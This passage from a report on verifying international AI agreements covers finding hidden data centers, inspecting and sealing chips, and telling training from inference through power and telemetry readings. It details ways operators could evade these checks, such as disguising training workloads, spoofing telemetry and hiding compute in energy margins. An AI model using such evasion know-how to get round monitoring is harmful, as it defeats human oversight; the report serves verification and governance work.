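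Purchases for a large data center are hard to hide because it needs much more than AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests asking the suppliers of specialized components for their sales documents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) adds customs data, which governments could use to track key components across borders. An order for cooling towers and high-voltage transformers is unusual enough to follow up, but a small cluster may need only air conditioners, which thousands of ordinary businesses buy every week.

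More people are also likely to know about a larger site, because larger clusters need more repairs. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Many common faults in such clusters require somebody to unplug a part or clean a cable by hand. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs a technician about once a year. At that rate, a cluster the size of Meta's would need one nearly three times a day, and each technician is a possible whistleblower. One or two trusted people could look after a few hundred chips.

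### Searching the electricity records

Utility records offer another way to search, because a training cluster draws power day and night while most businesses close in the evening. Koopmanschap and Barten disagree sharply with Parshall about how small a cluster the records can reveal.

Koopmanschap and Barten look mainly at how much power a cluster uses. A utility would certainly notice a constant demand of 10 MW, but it has other customers that use as much. They cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Other large power users include smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. A 1 MW cluster's demand resembles that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A 100 kW cluster is one among millions of medium-sized commercial customers, and Koopmanschap and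 Barten see nothing in its power use that would identify it.

Parshall also looks at how steady the demand is and finds that trusted records could reveal much smaller clusters. The smallest cluster in the analysis has 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft would leave outside monitored facilities. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 households, which practically rules out hiding it in a home. Among businesses, the useful measure is the load factor:

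**load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand**

A typical business has a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock has one close to 1. Parshall examined 796 buildings with an average demand above 50 kW and found only six whose load factor exceeded 0.9 in a typical month, even though other steady users of power, such as refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges, may be numerous. This was a convenience sample, but the share was even lower in a larger model of American commercial buildings.

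A utility can also compare the power that leaves a substation along a line with the total recorded by the customers' meters on that line. The two should match apart from small losses, so a larger gap suggests an unreported load. Parshall tested this idea on measurements from the Caltech campus. Once the known loads were subtracted, the background noise was 3.6 to 5.3 kW, so a 26 kW cluster would stand out when it switched on, even during the day.

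Utilities already use electricity readings to catch thieves. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the sites and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility flagged smaller loads, giving police the names of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW.

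The comparison with cannabis growers is limited because the growers did not control the electricity company. Parshall's result applies to a country searching its own territory with records it trusts, so it would help a government catch a company that was training in secret. A government that was itself cheating could alter the records before a foreign verifier saw them. Parshall also excludes clusters that generate their own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider self-generation a fairly easy way to avoid this kind of monitoring at any scale.

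Even with honest records, a cluster is much harder to spot if it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that the business would have to use at least five times as much power as the cluster, since a cluster using a larger share would be noticeable. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide 20,000 H100s, which would draw 32 MW with cooling. These sites are refineries, steel mills, chemical plants and the like, and inspectors could visit all of them. The smallest clusters could be hidden at hundreds of thousands of sites.

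### What a search can find at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten combine these signals to judge whether a verifier could find sites of four sizes. The last column assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks similar | Result of a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of towers or chillers | A small number of heavy industrial sites | Found |
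| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Other data centers, cryptocurrency mines, factories | Mostly found |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Often missed |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | No distinguishing feature |

Clusters become much harder to find as their size falls from 10,000 chips to 1,000, because the smaller ones lack cooling towers and many more buildings look like them. Combining detection methods helps, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still have an unusual electricity bill.

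Given the training runs in the table, a search should therefore find a site that can complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which needs 29,000 H100-equivalents. It would often miss a site built for 10^25 FLOP and would almost never find one built for 10^24. Existing proposals set thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A search for buildings could support the loosest of these against a violator who trains quickly, but it could not support Scher and colleagues' limit by itself. It also would not reliably catch a violator who spread 10^26 FLOP over two years on 2,000 chips.

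The growth of legitimate data centers does little to change this. The largest site on Epoch AI's map had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Colossus 2 now has more than 18 times as many. The largest sites have become impossible to overlook, but a violator doesn't need a site that large to break a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

### How good the evidence is

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes largely from one classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

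Four misses are very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't state how many larger sites the classifier found. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one large site in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the classifier mistakes a factory for a data center. A verifier searching a whole country would need that figure, because factories are far more common than data centers.

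They warn that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open analysis, which shows that clusters of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't be. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

The limit is based on power, since Clymer's sites were sorted by megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten converted it to a chip count at 1 kW per H100-equivalent. At Colossus 2's rate of 0.84 kW, a 10 MW site would hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents, and that number will keep rising as chips become more efficient.

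The second piece of evidence is Epoch AI's map. By the time the world total had reached 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the sites on the map held 5.2 million, or 26%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the map covered 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but the 15% dates from the map's launch in November 2025, when it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million worldwide.

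Coverage has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44% coverage across 86 sites in September 2026. The estimate for December 3 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, and the map now has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. A small research group without secret intelligence has located roughly half of the world's AI computing power in about a year.

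The other half is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has only recently begun to expand outside the United States. Epoch acknowledges a gap in its coverage below 100 MW, where many data centers could together hold a significant share of AI computing power. That threshold is about ten times the power of the smallest sites Clymer's classifier could recognize, because it is harder to know where to look for a data center than to recognize one.

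Epoch usually starts its search for a data center with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi and read elsewhere that some were in Madison County. Analysts then scanned satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Occasionally they find data centers by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

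Neither Clymer's test nor Epoch's map shows how well a verifier would do in a country that published nothing. The closest case is China, where Epoch analyzed Huawei's data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in November 2026. Epoch estimated the site's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. So outsiders can study a Chinese site of that size, though Huawei may not have been trying to hide it.

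### Deliberate concealment

Concealment weakens all these signals. An operator might put the chips underground or in a factory that already has large cooling equipment, and might generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this as the least studied part of their analysis. They expect that about a million chips would remain without a known owner, which sets a rough but high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

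Finding underground sites requires different tools, such as ground sensors that pick up the vibration of fans and compressors. These sensors have to be close to the site, so they can be used to check a suspected location but not to search a whole country. The operator could also dampen the vibration. Intercepting communications has limited promise because the heavy traffic in a training run stays on the cluster's internal network.

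The seabed is probably not the place to look first, because Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely. They conclude that a state could in principle train a large model on the seabed, but at high cost and with long delays, mainly because it could not easily repair the network.

How much to trust a search of a hostile state is currently a matter of judgment. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for managing AI development by agreement, estimates how a secret project might fare. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about this and remain substantially uncertain. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's cooperation. If the agencies already have such methods, the public estimates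 are too pessimistic, but a verifier could not easily show the evidence to other parties to the agreement.

### Visible buildings and invisible computation

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images from space, published a picture of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. The picture was sharp enough to show which cooling systems and substations were active. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two AI data centers, in Memphis and in the United Arab Emirates, with the milestones their owners had announced. Such images can show whether a data center has been built and is operating as announced, but not what work its chips are doing.

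Even for sites it has studied closely, Epoch sometimes can't tell which company uses the chips, or what share of them it uses. AI developers rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. A site running all its cooling fans also looks the same from above whether it is serving customers or training a model.

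## Inspecting a declared data center and confirming a shutdown

Inspectors have to go inside a data center to learn more than a satellite image can show. Their job is easiest if the agreement requires the chips to be off, because they can then ignore code and models. They only have to confirm that every declared chip is there, that there are no undeclared chips on the site, and that nothing is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. The main weakness is that visits take a lot of labor and leave gaps that seals, cameras and power meters have to cover.

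### The owner's declaration

An inspection starts with the country's register of its clusters. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country has 120 days to bring its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit this register. It lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects between them. The country updates it at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, because otherwise an owner could write off working chips as scrap and take them elsewhere.

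*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection procedure for enforcing US export controls that would also suit a pause. Before the visit, the owner sends an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan or map of the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), and the shipping and receiving records. The owner also sends the names and credentials of everyone who will escort the inspectors.

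The inspectors compare these documents with one another and with outside records. US export filings help only a little because they show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are at a given site today. Without an independent record, an owner could leave chips off the inventory, so a perfect match between inventory and racks would prove little. Even a rough estimate of how many chips to expect can be useful, though. If a buyer has received far more chips than the building can hold, the inspectors know something is wrong.

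### Counting by serial number

Once they arrive, the inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the inventory and ask to see those chips, which reveals whether any have left the site. They should also pick racks at random from the floor plan and look up every chip there in the inventory, to find any that the owner never declared.

People can fake serial number labels. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, they fooled inspectors with dummy servers that carried copied serial numbers and the manufacturer's labels, after the real servers had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that the equipment works, check the labels for tampering,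 and verify their escorts' credentials.

A stronger test uses the secret cryptographic key that each advanced AI chip contains. The inspector sends the chip a challenge, and only a chip with the right key can produce the right answer. This takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest it as a confirmation after the serial-number check. The chip must be switched on, so inspectors have to do the test before the shutdown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that it is not publicly known how well the H100's key would withstand a capable state's attack. If a state could extract the key, it could make another device pass for the missing chip.

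The inspectors photograph what they have checked, with the time and place recorded in each image. Their report lists the serial numbers, any discrepancies and the owner's explanations, and becomes the baseline for the next visit.

### How many chips to check

Nobody can examine 100,000 chips in a short visit, but a random sample is often enough. If a share f of the chips is irregular (missing, fake or swapped) and inspectors check n chips at random, then

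**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If a fraction f of the chips is irregular, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a regular chip, so the probability that all n checks do is (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the chips are irregular, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If 1% of the chips are irregular, 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. But 1% of the larger site is 1,000 chips. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of detection at a site with 100,000 H100s, and how much training the irregular chips could do elsewhere in 100 days at 40% utilization.

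| Irregular chips | Share of the site | Checks needed | Training possible in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 | 0.016% | about 18,700 | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |

A sample of 300 is adequate for a limit of 10^25 FLOP or higher, because 1,000 missing chips would need most of a year to reach it. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same chips would need only a month, so inspectors would have to look for smaller losses. If a check takes five minutes, 300 checks take one inspector 25 hours, and 3,000 checks take ten inspectors just as long. At a large site, 3,000 checks are feasible, but 18,700 probably are not.

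The real chance of detection can be much lower than the formula gives. H100s usually sit in servers of eight, and a scheme like the one alleged in the Super Micro indictment replaces whole servers. Suppose 1% of the servers are dummies. If inspectors save time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, they check 304 chips but make only 38 independent draws, so their chance of finding a dummy is 32%. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would raise it to 95%. The formula is also accurate only if inspectors recognize every irregular chip they check. If half the fakes pass, the 95% falls to 78%.

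### Switching off and sealing the racks

An idle server can start work again within seconds. For inspectors to confirm a shutdown, the owner has to cut the electricity to the racks. Staff turn off the machines, open the circuit breakers that feed them and lock the breakers in that position. They can also unplug the power cables or the interconnect, which makes a restart slower.

The inspectors then put seals on the breakers and racks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long used such seals. Each has a unique identifier and shows whether anyone has opened it, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* explains. A seal can't stop the owner from switching the power back on, and it provides evidence of tampering only if someone checks it.

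Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera at a data center in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded by the other. Each camera should also have a digital certificate that proves which device the footage came from, since the owner could otherwise replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. Nuclear inspectorates also combine cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around a guarded object, so a cheat would have to fool both systems at once.

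Power meters provide the third kind of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a site's actual power draw with the amount its declared chips should use, since a surplus could point to undeclared chips. This works far better when the declared chips are off. A meter accurate to within 1% could be off by 1 MW at a site drawing 100 MW, enough to hide about 600 H100s and their cooling. If the site is shut down and draws only 500 kW for lighting, security and ventilation, the error falls to 5 kW, enough to hide about three. Inspectors still have to confirm that the 500 kW is going to those uses, perhaps by having staff switch off one circuit at a time. They also need meters on the generators and batteries, because a meter on the grid connection would miss power supplied on site.

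On return visits, inspectors examine the seals, compare the meter readings with the camera footage and draw a new random sample. Repeated sampling also makes smaller losses easier to detect. If 0.1% of the chips are missing, one visit with 300 checks has a 26% chance of revealing it, and four such visits have a 70% chance if the chips stay missing. Inspectors could make some visits by video. Staff would carry a camera wherever the inspector directs and hold up a code to show that the picture is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as cheaper but less effective than a visit in person.

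Monitoring large sites would take a manageable amount of equipment. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Epoch AI's map shows about half the world's AI computing power at 99 sites.

### What a shutdown costs

A complete shutdown is the simplest state to verify, since any sign of activity is a violation, but it is also the most disruptive, since inference stops along with training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), like Koopmanschap and Barten, treats it as a last resort for cases in which states don't trust subtler monitoring, and would let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, similarly requires a site to switch off its chips if the agreement's technical body decides that it can't otherwise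 be sure what the site is doing. Inspectors must then continually verify that the chips stay off.

The hardware also loses value while it stands idle. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them cost about $3.1 billion. If they stay useful for four years, a site with that many chips loses about $2 million of their value each day it is shut down, not counting lost revenue or harm to users. Owners therefore have a strong reason to accept more intrusive monitoring if it lets them keep their chips running. Countries could also shut some buildings completely and concentrate inference in others, so that fewer sites need the harder checks.

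### How soon the chips could restart

A shutdown leaves the chips intact, so the agreement also depends on how much warning the other parties would get if one of them switched the chips back on:

**warning = time to restart + time to finish the training run − time until someone notices**

The time to restart depends on how thoroughly staff took the cluster apart. Closing the breakers to restore power takes minutes. Starting thousands of servers and replacing the parts that fail would probably take hours or days. If staff had removed the interconnect and stored it elsewhere under joint seal, reinstalling it could take weeks.

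The time needed to finish the run depends on the compute limit. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, 10^25 in three days and 10^26 in a month. A developer could also save a partly trained model before the shutdown and resume training it later. If a run of 10^26 FLOP was 90% complete when the pause began, the rest would take three days on the same cluster.

If meters transmitted their readings live, other parties could notice a restart within minutes. Inspectors who relied on visits alone might notice too late. If they came every 90 days, a violator could restart after one visit, finish a run of 10^26 FLOP and switch everything off two months before the next visit. The broken seals would then prove the violation, but nobody could undo it. As Barnett points out, states can't verify that every copy of a model has been deleted.

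Live readings don't leave enough time to enforce the lowest limits. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a country has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform five times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP before the acknowledgment was due. Removing the interconnect is worthwhile for such a low limit because it delays the start of training. The draft also mentions mechanisms for the agreement's council to disable chips remotely, but these would need further development before rival states could trust them.

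A country could also abandon the agreement openly. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. If a country expelled the inspectors from its data centers, this would warn the other countries, and they could respond during the time it needed to restart the data centers and train a model.

### Routine visits and resident inspectors

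Inspectors need a right of entry to do any of this, and nuclear treaties offer models for it. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organization, ten of these were short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The other eight were for sites with only non-deployed systems. The center also reports that every missile had a unique identifier and that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new one left the factory. A chip register with serial numbers and notice of transfers follows the same design.

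Data centers would need many more visits than missiles did. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would reach each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map about once every five and a half years. Infrequent visits were acceptable for missiles because a state needs a long time to build and deploy a militarily significant number of them, but a training run can be over in a month.

Large data centers therefore need inspectors who stay on site. This has a precedent too: START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, provided for continuous monitoring as well as visits. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gives the procedures for both. In civilian industry, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, the 99 sites would need about 200 inspectors, a small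 staff for such an important agreement. Smaller sites would be harder to staff because there are far more of them.

Resident monitors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 stayed at the factory gate and couldn't enter the site. Scher and colleagues report that the monitors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. This was enough because a missile can't be moved without a large vehicle. A person could carry a chip out in a backpack, so monitors at a data center need access to the racks or at least a camera pointed at them.

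### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only declared sites, so a party that suspects an undeclared one needs the right to demand a challenge inspection. The model for this is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The table compares the convention's rules with the draft for AI. Most of the convention's rules listed there are set out in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

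| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block the inspection | Three quarters of the Executive Council, without the votes of the two countries involved | Any member of the Executive Council |
| Latest time for access | 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Who inspects | No citizens of either country involved | Inspectors whom both countries have approved |
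| Searches at the exit | Vehicles, but not people or private cars | People and vehicles |

The draft sets faster and stricter rules at the gate than the Convention does, because evidence of a computation is easier to remove. Under the Convention, the inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive, and five days can pass before they enter an undeclared site. A chemical plant can't easily remove every trace in that time, and inspectors may take air, soil and wastewater samples. A computation leaves no residue, and an operator can stop it in seconds, erase the logs and send the most important drives out in an employee's pocket, which the Convention's rules would not prevent.

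An operator can't remove a cluster of 100,000 chips in 24 hours, or even in five days, and the site's cooling and power supply would reveal the cluster even if they could. An operator could remove a few hundred chips in one night. Challenge inspections are therefore a good way to confirm a suspected large site but a much weaker one for small sites.

The draft is weaker on who can block an inspection. Its council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft lets both powers use their own intelligence services, but these can't compel access to a site. If the parties want challenge inspections to deter the two countries most able to cheat, they should adopt the Convention's voting rule instead. The draft also caps challenge inspections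 at 20 a year in each country, a limit that could easily be reached in the first year if there are many suspicions.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, which is also a reason for caution. Scher and colleagues themselves write that a precedent shows that a mechanism is feasible but doesn't show that it will work.

In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on checking Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons program. It later began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities, as Avellar and Grunewald recount. Similarly, inspectors who find every declared chip switched off still don't know whether chips are running at other sites.

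### Military and classified sites

Some of the relevant chips may be in military or intelligence data centers. Barnett expects that states may refuse to let rivals inspect these, which is a problem even if the sites contain nothing forbidden, because the rivals can't confirm that. Scher and colleagues propose that sensitive sites get fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. They concede that unequal treatment could look unfair and weaken the agreement. A cheating state would also know to put its chips in the sites with fewer visits.

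The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through "managed access". The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit the number of buildings that inspectors can choose to enter. It may limit access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Wherever it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the concern about compliance in another way.

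Inspectors can often get evidence of a shutdown without entering the building. A state that won't let foreigners into a classified building could show them the transformer and cables that supply it, along with any generators. An H100 draws about 1.6 kW including cooling, so a building whose total supply can't exceed 500 kW can't run more than about 300 of them. This would be good evidence under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which 300 chips would need more than 25 years to reach, but poor evidence under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which they would reach in about 100 days.

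Large military data centers that have to stay on remain a problem. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. States could build new data centers away from such sites and move some existing chips. If a state still refuses entry, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating the refusal itself as a violation, or presuming that it hides one. That would prevent a state from stalling indefinitely, but the other states would still not know what was in the building.

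### Protecting secrets during a visit

Companies and governments will object that inspectors could steal model weights or trade secrets. Harack and colleagues regard the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The worry about weights is reasonable, because an inspector with access to the right machine could copy a whole model in a single visit. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which would take about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second.

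A shutdown removes much of this risk. The chips' memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the weights remain only on storage drives. Inspectors don't need any data to count chips and seal breakers, so the owner can encrypt the drives or remove them before the inspectors arrive. To test a chip's identity cryptographically, staff could start the server from a blank drive, using software that both sides have examined. Inspectors could leave their own electronics outside and use cameras and meters that both sides have vetted.

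Legal safeguards would back up the physical ones. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from sites where they monitor training, and challenge inspectors may report only what bears on compliance. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidential information is as binding as the treaty's articles, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. But penalties deter individual inspectors more than they deter a government that sends an intelligence officer as an inspector.

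These measures protect the weights fairly well but do much less to protect the building. Anyone who counts the chips learns how many a company has, which types it buys and how it connects them, and competitors would pay for that information. Inspectors also see where the power enters and where the guards stand, and they meet employees whom their government might later try to recruit. The register gives the location of every large cluster, which would help an enemy plan an attack. Scher and colleagues count this partly as an advantage, since consolidated chips are easier for other countries to disable if their owner breaks the agreement, but a military planner in the inspected country would see it as a vulnerability.

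The safeguards also hinder inspectors in a challenge inspection, because an owner with the right to remove drives before the visit could remove the evidence. Inspectors don't need the drives at a site that shut down weeks ago, but if they suspect that a site was training a forbidden model the night before, the drives are where they would find the model and the logs.

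## Checking that a running data center is not training

After a shutdown, inspectors could treat activity at a declared data center as a violation. When existing models stay in service, they have to work out what the chips are doing, ideally without reading the owner's code or the customers' conversations. An operator can switch a server from answering customers to training just by loading different software.

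Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to tell training from serving customers, because the model generates its attempts at training tasks in the same way that it generates answers for customers. The weights can then be updated elsewhere, so a declared data center could generate the attempts while a much smaller hidden site updated the weights.

### How training differs from serving users

In each step of pretraining, a forward pass runs a batch of text through the model, a backward pass calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update makes the changes. Serving a user needs only forward passes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. An operator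 can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

Training also needs more memory than serving users. A server that answers users stores the model's weights, often at two bytes each or less, plus temporary data for each open conversation. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight because it also stores the proposed change to each weight and a running record of earlier changes. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, would need about 10.7 terabytes (TB) for training. Serving it at two bytes per weight would need about 1.3 TB, plus the conversation data.

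| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between racks | Very heavy at every step | Light while the model writes attempts, heavy when the weights change | Light, mostly text |
| Memory | Weights, proposed changes and a record of earlier changes | Like serving on some chips, like pretraining on others | Weights and notes on open conversations |
| Power | High, with a dip at each optimizer update | Mostly like serving, with bursts of training | Rises and falls with demand |

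The middle column is the hardest to check for, because checks that look for the signs of pretraining can miss the chips that generate attempts at tasks, and these may be most of the chips in the training run.

### Classifying work from chip and power readings

The cheapest check uses readings that Nvidia's chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic in and out of the chip. None of the readings contains text, weights or code. The recordings covered about 117 chip-hours on nine types of chip while they trained models, ran finished models or did unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency. Given 30 seconds of readings, a classifier correctly judged whether a chip was training in 98.2% of cases.

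Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier averaged 95.2% against new disguises, or 92.2% with the disguises designed by someone who had studied its inner workings. The hardest of those went undetected more than half the time. Training on several chips at once was much harder to disguise, and the classifier recognized at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because a forbidden run would need hundreds or thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

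False alarms are a practical problem at large sites. The classifier flagged about 3% of the recordings in which no training took place. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips and no training under way would set off about 3,000 false alarms at any moment. A verifier would have to look for chips that raise the alarm repeatedly, or for groups that raise it together.

The greater weakness is that the readings pass through software the owner controls. The owner could invent readings or replay old ones from a day of ordinary service. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if hardware prevents this.

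An inspector could avoid the problem by measuring power from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five seconds of readings, their classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. It mainly moves data to and from memory, so the chip draws less power than during the rest of the training step.

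Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained on three of them recognized the fourth at least 99% of the time in all but one case. The exception was a disguise that mixed small weight updates into ordinary inference, which the classifier caught only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. However, they designed the check with this disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence that the method would catch a new one.

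The experiment used one chip and three ways of adjusting an existing model, none of which was reinforcement learning. Every recording of training also contained at least one complete optimizer update. A step in a large training run can take 10 seconds or more, so a five-second recording might miss the update. Longer recordings would solve that, but inspectors would also need access to the power cables and some way to guard the sensors.

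### What a power meter can say about the amount of work

Inspectors could also use electricity to check how much computation a data center runs. If the owner declares a certain amount of inference, the meter should show enough energy for that work and no more. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much undeclared computation, whatever its purpose, could go undetected even with a perfectly accurate meter.

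The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. Someone who sees only the meter has to allow for the higher figure. An operator whose work really costs the lower one can spend the difference on something else:

**hidden operations ≤ (most energy the declared work could need − energy it really used) ÷ energy per hidden operation**

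Suppose the owner declares 10^20 operations, which could use anywhere from 110 to 219 megajoules. If they used only 110, the remaining 109 could power hidden work. The hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues measured on a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so 109 megajoules would be enough for up to about 4.3 × 10^19 hidden operations, or 43% as much as the declared work. The chip's idle power also varies, which leaves more room for hidden work. However, the hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

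In one demonstration, a chip did hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity while its total energy use still matched an honest run. The declared work took only 22% of capacity, so the chip performed nearly twice as many hidden operations as declared ones. The theoretical maximum was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work can use 8-bit numbers and run twice as fast. This maximum is pessimistic because it assumes hidden work uses only as much energy as multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing.

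A verifier who re-runs the declared work and measures the resources it actually uses can lower the maximum share of hidden work to 34%, but only by also knowing the chip's clock speed. Nobody yet has a deployable way to measure clock speed independently, and without it the maximum stays near 100%. Under the most favorable assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles the language model Kimpson and colleagues tested, the maximum falls to 5.9%. If that share held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach 10^24 operations in two days. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and leave open how the limit would change for a whole facility.

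### Slowing the links between racks

Inspectors could instead make large-scale training impractical by slowing the links between racks, which copies of a model use during training to exchange proposed changes to its weights. The owner would remove the high-speed cables between racks, and a device on the remaining connection would cap its data rate.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, use DeepSeek-R1 to show the size of the difference. At two bytes for the proposed change to each weight, one exchange comes to

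671 × 10^9 weights × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.34 TB.

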